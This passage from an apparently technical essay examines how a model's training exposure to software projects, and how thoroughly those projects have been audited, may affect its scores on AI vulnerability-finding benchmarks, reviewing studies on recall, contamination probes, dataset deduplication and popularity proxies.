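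Models have since improved on rare facts far more than one would have expected from either result. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated wrong answers where the model had never stored the fact from those where it had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. To test storage, they gave the model the original article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the missing detail. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts.

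Retrieval still depended on popularity. The comparison for Gemini-3-Pro uses the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| Gemini-3-Pro | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning first | 84.6% | 63.3% |

When the model could reason before answering, the gap in recall shrank from about 21 points to 12.5. So exposure still matters in frontier models, but increasingly because it affects how easily they retrieve a fact. These facts all come from Wikipedia, which leaves out many very obscure ones.

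Other recent results fit this picture reasonably well. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three strongest models recalled at least one verified answer for all but 2.19% to 2.65% of rare facts, but were much less reliable at giving every verified answer when there was more than one. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 recalled 47% of the information about the most popular subjects and 34% about less popular ones. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, recalled about 9% regardless of popularity, as the flat lower end of an S-curve would predict. Very obscure topics remain difficult. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model that Smith and colleagues tested, scored 0.90 on references about climate change and 0.43 on references about preventing school dropout in rural areas.

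### Frequent numbers and arithmetic

Finding a bug takes reasoning as well as recall. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model does arithmetic better with numbers that appear more often in its training data. A model that has learned the method should do about as well with 23 as with 24. The researchers counted how often individual numbers appear in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the model GPT-J, and how often pairs of numbers appear within five words of each other. They asked GPT-J to multiply and add.

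Given two worked examples, GPT-J answered 36% of multiplication problems correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the tenth of numbers that appeared most often in its training data than on the tenth that appeared least often. On addition, where it scored 88% overall, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times, so the gaps cannot be simply due to the model never having seen them.

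Some of the gap probably has causes other than exposure. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Without a retraining experiment, it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. The same kind of confounding affects hacking scores. GPT-J is also tiny by current standards, with 6 billion parameters, so nobody should expect gaps this large in a 2026 model. Still, the study is a good reason to check for frequency effects in tasks that are supposed to measure reasoning.

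More recent evidence on reasoning is mixed. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025) took questions such as whether two presidents could have met while both were in office and replaced the famous people with obscure ones. Errors rose noticeably, even for OpenAI's o1. But in *CommonWhy* (2026), which asks for causal explanations, o3 scored 68.5% on the more popular half of the subjects and 67.9% on the less popular half. The two results could differ because o3 is newer, because the questions are of a different type, or because splitting subjects into halves gives a milder contrast than replacing famous people with obscure ones.

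### Rarely used programming interfaces

Application programming interfaces (APIs) are the named functions through which one program uses another. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built CloudAPIBench, a test of 622 short Python tasks that each require the model to call a particular function of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They measured each function's frequency by counting definitions and calls with the same name in relevant files of The Stack v2, one of the largest public collections of code. A call passes if the function exists and accepts the arguments given.

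| Occurrences in The Stack v2 | GPT-4o | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.7% | 57.3% |
| 10 or fewer | 38.6% | 24.7% |

StarCoder2's developers trained it on The Stack v2, so the count is close to a direct measure of that model's exposure, but only a proxy for GPT-4o's. Both models did much worse on rarer functions. Jain and colleagues chose functions of varied complexity within each group to reduce the chance that rare functions were simply harder to call, but they did not retrain a model, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the trivia experiment. The task is much closer to hacking, however, because an agent writing an exploit often has to call unfamiliar functions with exactly the right arguments.

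Popularity can also influence which version of a program a model defaults to. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming problems from the question site Stack Overflow and asked them to note the version of every library they used. The models repeatedly chose the same few versions. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the answers named version 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions have been published. For numpy, a numerical library, 43% named version 1.24.3.

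These favourites were old versions, with median release dates between 9 and 31 months before each model's knowledge cutoff. One Qwen model had a cutoff of January 2026, but the median release date of the versions it named was June 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that older versions have had more time to accumulate mentions in documentation and other projects' files. This is sensible, but they did not count the mentions. Models might also have picked up the same habits from training on one another's output.

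If the explanation is right, a model may be more familiar with a project's code from two years before the training cutoff than with its latest code. Familiarity may therefore affect results more on reproduction and exploitation benchmarks, which use older code, than in searches of current code.

The same study shows that a model may fail to apply information about a flaw even if that information was in its training data, so an evaluator who finds a bug report there should not assume that the model used it when it was relevant. GPT-5.4 named a version for 95% of the libraries it used, and 46% of its answers included at least one library version with a known vulnerability. Across the ten models, between 72% and 91% of the CVEs involved were public before the model's cutoff. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference.

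### When the model can read the text

Giving a model the relevant text changes how its accuracy varies with exposure. Kandpal and colleagues gave a family of open models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, and the original pattern reversed: the models now did somewhat worse on questions with many relevant documents. People also do worse on those questions, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler once the text is available. Supplying the three best-matching paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also improved the models' accuracy at every level of frequency, again most for rare facts.

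Bad search results can make a model's answers worse. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one retrieved paragraph per question. With the paragraph, its answer changed from wrong to right on 17% of questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second.

Documentation has similar effects when models write code. When Jain and colleagues gave a small StarCoder2 model the name and arguments of the correct function, its average score on CloudAPIBench rose from 42% to 87%. When they gave GPT-4o documentation that matched the correct function only half the time, its score on rare functions rose from 39% to 48%, but its score on common ones fell from 94% to 55%.

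Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, studied four less common Python libraries and found that documentation improved performance by 83% to 220%, with example code helping most. These gains are close to a best case, because the documentation included the examples from which the researchers had made the tasks. Two of the libraries also show why GitHub stars can be a poor proxy for exposure. Polars has 32,300 stars and GeoPandas has 4,700, yet about twice as many code files on GitHub import GeoPandas, so ranking the two by stars would probably reverse their order of exposure in code.

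Documentation may help much less when the work is harder. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested models on library versions they were unlikely to have seen and gave them exactly the right specifications. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 30% to 39%, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters improved from 36% to 44%. Reading the specification was clearly not enough, though the remaining failures could reflect difficult tasks as well as unfamiliar libraries.

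### From recalling facts to finding bugs

A hacking agent usually receives the program's source code, which should weaken the effect of exposure because the agent can look up a function's name instead of having to remember it. A Wikipedia passage weakens the effect for the same reason. If so, *b* should be smaller in a hacking test than the 10 points per tenfold increase in exposure that BLOOM showed on trivia.

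The comparison with retrieval is imperfect, however. The Wikipedia passage was 300 words long and stated the answer. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of lines, with no indication of where the flaw is. The agent has to decide what to read, so it is often more like a model with an unreliable search engine.

Seeing source code may also help a model recall what it learned in training. Calderon and colleagues found that models could not recall many facts from a bare question but could complete them when given the original surrounding text. A few hundred lines of curl might similarly help a model recall a bug report that it could not recall from the name alone. Supplying the code would then both reduce the need for memory and make memory easier to use. The trivia studies cannot show which effect is larger in a hacking test.

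Familiarity could still help an agent in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

**Locating code.** A model that remembers a project's layout could go straight to the right file. The agent in the CyberGym run described earlier spent effort finding code, but the run doesn't show that a more familiar model would have spent less. The savings may also be small, since an agent can search a repository for a function name in seconds. Familiarity probably helps most when the code is very large or the agent has a tight budget. Experiments that rename the functions and files in familiar code, covered in a later section, test this link more directly than any study of trivia can.

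To crash an image library, an agent has to produce a file that the library will accept. Remembering a file's layout is much like remembering a fact or a function's arguments, so the trivia and CloudAPIBench results are fairly good, though indirect, evidence that exposure helps with this step. The exposure that matters may be to the format rather than the project. The PNG format is described all over the internet, so the few mentions of an obscure program that reads PNG images would understate what the model knows.

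Models have read about buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) in thousands of projects. That knowledge carries over to unseen software, so it counts as skill and an evaluator should not adjust for it. Knowing that one project's developers keep making the same mistake in the same parser is familiarity with that project. The frequency studies above test neither kind of knowledge.

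The evidence is therefore strong that exposure improves recall, but thin that it helps a model find bugs. The retraining experiment directly supports the link to recall, though only for facts. CloudAPIBench shows a correlation between exposure and correct use of an interface. The retrieval experiments directly show that supplying the right text shrinks the effect of exposure on trivia and simple function calls. None of these studies measured whether a model finds more bugs in software it has read more about. The closest result so far is the small advantage that code models had on CVEFixes, mentioned earlier.

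The effect of exposure should also vary with how much of the necessary knowledge is missing from the repository. To exploit a flaw with only the source code, an agent must remember or reinvent published techniques for getting past the target's defences. Patching a flaw from a full bug report needs much less outside knowledge. Estimating a single *b* across both kinds of task would probably understate how much familiarity helps with exploitation and overstate how much it helps with patching.

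## Estimating how often a model has seen a project

To estimate *b*, an evaluator needs to estimate the model's exposure to each project in the benchmark. Nobody outside a frontier lab can measure this directly, because the labs keep their training data secret. The closest substitute is a count of how often each project appears in a public training dataset. An evaluator can also test what the model remembers about each project, or fall back on popularity figures such as GitHub stars. Each method has large errors, so it makes sense to check them against one another.

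### Counting in open collections

A model can encounter a project in several kinds of text, and each could help with a different part of a hacking task. For curl, an evaluator could search for them like this:

| Kind of text | What to search for | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own source files | Files whose recorded repository is curl's | Layout and function names |
| Copies inside other projects | Names of internal functions, which begin with `Curl_` | The same code, often in an old version |
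| Documentation and discussion | "libcurl", or "curl" together with a word such as "HTTP" | How the program behaves and how people use it |
| Vulnerability write-ups | CVE identifiers | Past bugs, possibly including the test's answers |

Adding these counts together would hide how much the sources differ in what a model can learn from them. One good write-up of a past bug in the curl code that parses a server's reply might teach a model far more about that code than ten thousand forum posts about downloading files with curl. The last row also overlaps with contamination, so an evaluator will want that count separately.

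*SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient starting point for source files. Its public catalogue lists the repository and path of 52.1 million files, a 40% sample of the ten largest languages in a code collection called Stack-Edu. An evaluator can count a project's files in the catalogue and multiply by 2.5 to estimate the total. The catalogue omits files larger than 200 kilobytes and gives each distinct file one representative repository, so an evaluator can learn little from it about copies.

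Filtering by licence can make these counts badly misleading. Stack-Edu is a subset of The Stack v2, which includes permissively licensed and unlicensed code but not copyleft code, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). A copyleft licence requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. The Linux kernel and GNU Binutils, which is the largest source of CyberGym tasks, both have copyleft licences. An evaluator who relied on The Stack v2 would find very little of either project's source code and might conclude that models have barely seen them, even though a frontier lab may not have applied the same filter.

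### How the search tools work

Reading through a trillion words for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of whatever follows it. For the word "banana", the entries in order are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

All the entries that begin with "an" are in one block, so the program counts occurrences of "an" by finding where the block starts and ends. The distance between those points is the count, which here is two. The program finds each end by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps even for a trillion entries. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), infini-gram counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. Its public interface covers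 the well-known open training collections Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

Infini-gram's index is several times as large as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed its index to 44% of the size of the text and indexed 46 terabytes, including three crawls of the public web from early 2025. It also searches the raw characters, whereas Infini-gram searches tokens and can miss a name if the tokenizer split it differently in different places. Anyone with a different collection has to build a new index, but this has become much easier. *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) indexed the Pile in 37 minutes on a server with one graphics processor.

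*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes WIMBD, a tool that uses an inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word, like the index of a book. WIMBD counts the documents that contain a phrase, whereas infini-gram's basic count is the number of times the phrase occurs. The document count is usually the better measure, because a single log file might mention curl 5,000 times. It is also closer to what Kandpal and colleagues counted for trivia.

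WIMBD and infini-gram both match exact text, and many projects have ordinary words for names. "Curl", for example, can also mean an operation in vector calculus, an exercise or a lock of hair. Both tools can search for documents that contain several terms at once, which removes many of the wrong matches but also some right ones. Another option is to read a sample of the matches. If a million documents contain "curl" and 30 out of 100 sampled documents are about the software, the estimate is 300,000, with a margin of error of roughly 90,000 either way. That margin is only about 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, or around 1.5 points on the line fitted to BLOOM's trivia scores.

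### What cleaning does to the count

Builders of code datasets remove many duplicate files before training. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, found that nearly 75% of the GitHub files they collected were exact copies of other files. They computed a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files and practically always different otherwise. From each group of files with the same hash, they kept the copy from the repository with the most stars.

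They then removed nearly identical files. A common way is to break each file into overlapping runs of five tokens, then divide the number of distinct runs that two files share by the number that appear in either. If the result reaches a threshold, often 0.7, the files count as duplicates.

Suppose 1,000 repositories contain identical copies of one file from a compression library, and another 20 contain slightly edited versions, all different from one another:

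| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Files collected from GitHub | 1,020 |
| Files left after removing identical copies | 21 |
| Files left after removing near-identical copies | 1 |
| Times the model reads the file, if training repeats the code three times | 3 |

Counting copies on GitHub would overstate the model's exposure to this file by a factor of 340. The error is about 2.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which would shift a prediction on the BLOOM line by 25 points.

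The surviving copy may also be listed under another project. If a famous program bundles the compression library, that program's repository probably has more stars, so Huang and colleagues' rule would keep the bundled copy and discard the library's own. Counting files by repository would therefore underestimate the model's exposure to the library. Searching for a distinctive line of the library's code avoids this problem.

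*StarCoder* (2023) describes removing near-duplicate code files but not duplicate discussions in GitHub issues, because the model's builders thought duplicates there were unlikely. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile were duplicates, which they attributed to its builders deliberately repeating some sources. A model trained on the Pile sees those repeats, so an evaluator should count them.

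Filtering changes the counts further. *Dolma* (2024) removed data-heavy files such as JSON and CSV from its code. Huang and colleagues cut their Java code by more than half, from 449 to 200 gigabytes. They also deleted copyright notices, which appeared at the top of more than 15% of files. An evaluator who searched that collection for curl's copyright line would find hardly any copies of curl's code.

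Builders then decide how often to repeat each source. *Olmo 3* (2025) is the report on a family of open models with documented pretraining data, and it gives the amounts before and after this step:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Average repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code (Stack-Edu) | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |

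A token of code in the original pool therefore counted for about as much as five tokens of web text. These are averages, and the builders repeated text more often when they judged it to be of higher quality, so the figure for a particular page could be quite different. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar policy for code. Mellum2's developers trained it on their raw code collection three times and repeated no dataset more than four times.

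The estimates so far assume that the collection contains one version of each project. Some newer collections include the history of changes, which can greatly raise exposure. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured how much text this history adds in 306 randomly chosen active repositories. Storing every version of every file took 19 times as much text as the current code in the typical repository, and 89 times as much in a separate group of mature projects. Removing identical files barely changed these figures, because nearly every version differs from the last by at least a few lines. Removing near-identical files reduced the total to about twice the current code in both groups.

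Training on version history could therefore affect the comparison between famous and obscure projects, because famous projects tend to have longer histories. Few labs are likely to use every version in full, and Chopra describes the full history as the largest collection anyone could build. But even partial histories repeat a lot of text. In the mature projects, changes that touched only one file produced 17.5 times as much text as the current code.

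Version history also makes contamination harder to rule out. Chopra looked at 2,229 bug fixes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and their fixes from 12 Python projects. The median fix was still present in 18 later versions of the files it changed. A search for only the original fixed file could therefore easily miss a fix that the collection contains in a later version.

### Asking the model what it remembers

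Counts come from a public collection, and the model may have been trained on something else. A recall probe tests the model itself, but it measures familiarity, which depends on both exposure and how well the model retains and retrieves what it was trained on.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a staged recall test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked by hand. It worked as follows:

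1. Human experts divided each bug report into pieces and ordered them from broad to specific.
2. They showed the model the task's identifier and a few of the pieces, but none of the project's code, the fix or the tests.
3. They compared its answer with the real fix and looked for specific details that the model had not yet been shown.
4. They then revealed more of the report, or stopped and asked for more concrete evidence of recall.

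The experts sorted the evidence into four grades: nothing useful, the right files or function names, the logic of the fix, and actual lines from the fix or details of its tests. Every model, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and evidence of the highest grade on more than 18%.

The 18% figure is more convincing because a model can often work out a file name without having seen the task. In one task from Django, a programmer writes a method called `get_FOO_display()` and Django overwrites it. Anyone who knows Django well could guess that the fault is in the code that defines database fields. A correct guess would show familiarity with Django, but not that the model had seen this bug report.

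Running the same test on bugs reported after the model's knowledge cutoff would show how often the experts see "leakage" where there cannot be any. If they saw it in 30% of those cases, then a rate of 65% on the older tasks would suggest real recall in about half of them, since (65 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 0.5. Chopra cites a study that made a similar comparison, in which models that saw only the text of a bug report named the right files more often for SWE-bench Verified than for reports outside the benchmark. Chen and colleagues, whose work a later section covers, also found that most models solved fewer tasks after the researchers disguised the code.

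A test on security flaws had the opposite result. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Each model received a project's name, the ID of a code change and the first half of the developer's message describing it, and had to complete the message. No model reproduced any of the 100 messages, even when answers sharing only 75% of their words with the original counted as matches. The models also failed to complete any of 100 functions.

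| | Staged test | *Chasing Shadows* |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 500 bug reports from popular Python projects | 100 messages and 100 functions from C and C++ projects |
| What the model gets | Task identifier and a growing part of the report | Project name, change identifier and half of the text |
| What counts as recall | Any specific detail not yet shown | Nearly the whole text, almost word for word |
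| Result | Over 65% for every model | 0 of 100 for every model, on both tasks |

A model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it, so Evertz and colleagues seem to go too far in treating this result as strong evidence that the models had not trained on the data. A model that had trained on these messages and could reproduce 1% of them would still fail on all 100 about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The result does show that the models could probably reproduce fewer than about 3% of such messages, but they could still have trained on every one.

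The rate will probably be low. Models memorise text more reliably the more often it appears, and a message about a routine change may appear only a few times. A change's identifier is also a poor cue for recall because it is a long string of random-looking characters. Finally, a model can fail to retrieve something it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found for facts from Wikipedia.

Evertz and colleagues tried to address two of these doubts. Developers train models not to recite their training data, so they trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,000 complete messages to weaken any such restraint. It still reproduced none. They also searched for the projects' web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found no matches. But they searched only the crawls listed in the GPT-3 paper, and GPT-3 is much older than most of the models they tested. Builders of code collections also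 tend to get their files from GitHub or software archives rather than web crawls, so the missing addresses are weak evidence.

The best way to interpret a failed probe is to test the probe on an open model, using text known to be in its training data. If the open model recalls only 2% of the messages it was trained on, then a score of zero on a closed model is very weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the text being probed.

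Evertz and colleagues also measured how much leaked answers can raise a model's score. They trained a small code model, CodeT5+, to recognise vulnerable functions, and added increasing shares of the test set to its training data. With 20% of the test leaked, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the leak, as one would expect if the model was memorising the leaked examples. The same leak would probably add less in pretraining, because here the model had ten rounds of training on this one task, with the leaked examples correctly labelled.

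Their survey suggests that researchers often ignore the problem. It covered 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that 47 of these (65%) had data leakage or probably had it, and only 10 of the 47 discussed it. In 27 of the 47, leakage was only likely, for example because the test data was online before the model's training cutoff. Elsewhere they put the share of affected papers at 57%.

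### Popularity figures as a substitute

Popularity figures are cheap and exist for almost any project, but they measure exposure only indirectly:

| Proxy | What it tracks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Attention from GitHub users | People buy them, and some major projects live outside GitHub |
| Forks | Copies that people make on GitHub, often to propose changes | Most of the copied files are identical, so deduplication removes them |
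| Downloads | Installations | Automated systems download the same package again and again |
| Dependent packages | Other code that uses the project | Many C and C++ projects are in no central registry, and few packages depend on finished applications |
| Web mentions | Documentation and discussion | Names are ambiguous and websites copy one another |
| OpenSSF criticality score | Importance and development activity | It mixes exposure with things that attract audits |

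Web mentions and dependent packages seem the most promising measures, since they count text and code that could end up in training data. Downloads are a less direct measure, because a small package that thousands of others install automatically can have an enormous number of downloads even though hardly anyone writes about it.

The criticality score comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It combines figures such as a project's age, its number of contributors, how often they change the code and how many other projects appear to depend on it. The score is meant to identify projects that deserve security work, so a high score may itself lead to an audit. This is a problem for an evaluator who wants to separate exposure from auditing. The score also gives weight to recent activity, so a finished library that has been widely discussed for twenty years could score too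 low for its exposure.

GitHub stars are the most popular proxy, but they have some obvious defects. Binutils has few stars partly because its developers work elsewhere and its GitHub repository is a mirror. According to *SantaCoder* (2023), more than 40% of the files in that model's code data came from repositories with no stars, so stars cannot distinguish between those repositories. Models may still have seen a project that has no stars. Huang and colleagues found that selecting code by stars could make a model worse, which gives model developers a reason to keep obscure projects in the training data.

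People also buy stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short time of one another. It found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that appeared to have run campaigns to get them.

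Fake stars are probably a small problem for benchmarks built from OSS-Fuzz. Most of them promoted short-lived repositories containing malware, which no benchmark builder would choose. The rest mainly promoted AI tools, blockchain projects and other applications and demonstrations, so an evaluator who tests models on newer AI software should be more careful. He and colleagues also found fake stars on many very popular projects, but relatively few on each, and they suspect that the fake accounts starred these projects to look normal. A bigger concern is that even genuine stars correlate only moderately with use, according to earlier research cited by He and colleagues.

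The evaluator should measure any proxy as of the model's knowledge cutoff. Suppose a project had 500 stars at the cutoff and 20,000 a year later. The later figure is 40 times as high, but the training data cannot include text written during that year. The evaluator can recover the earlier figure from GitHub's activity records, which date each star. A date one or two years before the cutoff may also be worth trying, because models tend to name library versions from well before the cutoff.

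Evidence on how well these proxies predict counts in training data is mostly indirect. PopQA and CloudAPIBench show that an outside measure can predict what a model recalls, but Polars and GeoPandas show that ranking by stars can put two projects in the wrong order. None of these studies compared the popularity of whole software projects with their counts in a training collection, so an evaluator should make that comparison before relying on a proxy.

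### What an inaccurate proxy does to the results

Suppose that a proxy, on a logarithmic scale, equals true exposure plus random noise. Leaving auditing aside for a moment, a straight line fitted to scores and the proxy has this slope:

measured slope = b × V(exposure) / (V(exposure) + V(noise))

V stands for variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. If half of the proxy's variance is noise, the fraction is one half and the measured slope is half its true value. With b = +8, the evaluator would measure only +4. This happens because very high proxy values are partly due to noise, so those projects' true exposure and scores are less extreme than the proxy suggests.

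Holding auditing constant makes the problem worse. Suppose exposure and noise both have a variance of 1, and differences in auditing account for half of the variance in exposure. Among projects with equal auditing, the variance of exposure falls to 0.5 but the variance of the noise stays at 1. The fraction is now 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, and the measured slope is about 2.7. An evaluator who did everything else right could still conclude that familiarity hardly matters.

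Noise also keeps an adjustment for the proxy from fully removing the effect of familiarity. Suppose a model scores 8 points higher on image libraries than on web frameworks, entirely because it has seen the image libraries ten times as often. If half of the proxy's variance within each group is noise, adjusting for the proxy removes only 4 of the 8 points, and the remaining 4 would look like a difference in skill.

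These results depend on the noise being unrelated to everything else, which is doubtful for popularity figures. For instance, a well-publicised audit might attract stars. The errors in the proxy would then rise with auditing and could bias the estimate in either direction.

### Calibrating on an open model and applying the result to a closed one

An evaluator can correct for some of this error by measuring how the proxies relate to real counts in a collection that is open to inspection:

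1. **Choose an open model with known training data.** Olmo 3 is a good candidate.
2. **Count the projects.** Include every project in the benchmark and a sample of obscure ones, with separate counts for source files, copies, discussion and vulnerability write-ups. Multiply each count by the number of times training repeated that source, such as 3 for Olmo 3's code.
3. **Collect the proxies.** Use their values from around the date when the builders collected the data.
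4. **Fit an equation that predicts the counts.** Put both sides on a logarithmic scale, include audit history if the later analysis will adjust for it, and test the equation on projects that were not used to fit it.
5. **Run recall probes on the open model.** If it remembers no more about projects with high counts than about those with low counts, the counts are probably measuring the wrong thing.
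6. **Predict exposure for the closed model.** Use proxy values from its own knowledge cutoff, and run the same recall probes to see whether the projects come out in roughly the predicted order.

The predicted exposure then replaces the raw proxy in the analysis. Suppose that in the equation from the fourth step, a tenfold increase in stars predicts an increase of only 0.5 in the base-10 logarithm of exposure. If scores rise by 4 points per tenfold increase in stars, they rise by 4 / 0.5 = 8 points per tenfold increase in exposure, which matches the true value of *b* in the example above. The correction also doubles the margin of error, so an analysis that uses a noisy proxy requires many more projects.

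A difference between the open and closed models is harmless if it changes exposure to every project in the same proportion. For example, if the closed model's developers repeated all their data five times as often, every project's exposure would rise by the same amount on a logarithmic scale and the slope would not change. Differences that affect only some projects are more serious. Training on copyleft code would give a model far more exposure to Linux and Binutils than the equation predicts, and training on full histories would do the same for mature projects.

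Kandpal and colleagues found that different text collections agreed closely about which facts were common, but code collections may agree less because their builders apply very different filters. The evaluator can repeat the analysis without copyleft projects, and again with the estimated exposure of mature projects raised several times over. If *b* changes sign between these versions, the exposure estimates are too poor to support a claim about familiarity in either direction.

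## Measuring how thoroughly a project has already been searched for bugs

An evaluator who has estimated a model's exposure to each project still needs to measure how much human review, automated testing and bug bounty work the project has already received. Popularity is a poor measure of this. If GitHub stars were used to measure both exposure and auditing, the two variables would be identical and no analysis could separate their effects. Popular software can also go largely unexamined. OpenSSL encrypted much of the web's traffic when researchers discovered the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, about two years after the flaw was introduced. OpenBSD is much less popular than Linux, but its developers had already audited it extensively for security flaws in the 1990s.

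### Whether popular software has more vulnerabilities

The popularity hypothesis is that a program's popularity affects how secure it is. Ruohonen and Ramadan tested it on PHP packages with data from Packagist, the main PHP package repository. They used six popularity figures, including installs, stars and dependent packages, as well as each package's number of releases. They measured insecurity by counting the vulnerabilities Packagist lists for each package. Many of these vulnerabilities have CVEs.

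Packages with at least one reported vulnerability were more popular on average, so the researchers concluded that the hypothesis holds. But the relationship is weak, and all seven figures together explained only about 5% of the variation in vulnerability counts. The best classifier they trained to identify vulnerable packages had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, which is the average of the share of vulnerable packages it flags and the share of other packages it doesn't. Using the number of releases alone gave 0.79. A classifier that was right 84% of the time in both groups would catch about 650 of the 777 vulnerable packages but wrongly flag about 61,000 others, because nearly all packages have no reported vulnerability.

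An earlier study of Java packages (Siavvas et al., 2018) concluded from correlations that popularity is not a reliable indicator of security. Ruohonen and Ramadan say their own result fails to replicate this, but the two are easy to reconcile, since a relationship can exist and still be too weak to rely on. Ruohonen and Ramadan don't say how the Java study counted vulnerabilities. This matters because a count of warnings from an automated tool, for example, would not depend on whether anyone had searched each package and reported what they found.

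Counting known vulnerabilities is the most common way to measure software security, according to *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022). But the count depends on both the quality of the code and the amount of searching. Here are two invented projects with the same number of reports:

| | Flaws at the start | Share found | Reported | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless code, little searching | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
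| Careful code, much searching | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |

Suppose a carelessly written project and a more carefully written one have the same number of past CVEs. An evaluator who used past CVEs to measure auditing would treat them as equally well audited, although a model would find the remaining flaws far more easily in the careless project.

CVE records from 2026 show how much searching can change the number of known bugs. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Software can't have become twice as buggy in a year, and the number of distinct people and organisations credited with finding flaws rose 2.6-fold over the same period. This suggests that much of the increase came from more searching, although few records name the tool the finder used.

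### Whether searching uses up the bugs

If searching uses up a program's flaws, people should report fewer and fewer of them over time. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested this with a standard model from software reliability research:

rate of discovery = N × b × e^(−b × t)

*N* is the number of flaws in the program at release, *b* is the rate at which people find each remaining flaw, and *t* is the time since release. With 100 flaws and *b* = 0.27 per year, people would at first find flaws at a rate of 27 a year. That rate would halve every 2.6 years and fall below 2 a year after a decade. If people instead keep finding flaws at a constant rate, there is no sign in the data that the flaws are running out, and the model's estimate of *N* is effectively infinite.

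Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of vulnerability discovery. He found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. He found one for Red Hat 6.2, but noted that other factors could explain it.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter then looked for depletion where it seemed most likely. They chose OpenBSD because its developers were known for hunting flaws and every change to its code was public. They searched old versions by hand to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 had entered the code. Of these, 87 were already in the first version studied, and new code could not add to that group. People reported 59 of the 87 in the first four years and 28 in the next three and a half. The researchers found strong statistical evidence that the reporting rate declined, but the decline was slow, with the flaws having a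 median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports don't record how many people examined the code, for how long, or how skilled they were. They also counted some groups of related flaws as one, which they say may exaggerate the trend towards depletion. Effort does seem to matter, since Neuhaus and Plattner found in *Software Security Economics* (2012) that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes to Mozilla's code rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports strong rises or falls in security bugs over time within individual projects, but no general trend across them.

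*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of data on Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. Yet in 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some of those flaws may be in code written after the study ended, but 271 is still a lot for a browser that people had searched for so long. It suggests that reports may decline because existing methods are running out of flaws they can find, even if many others remain.

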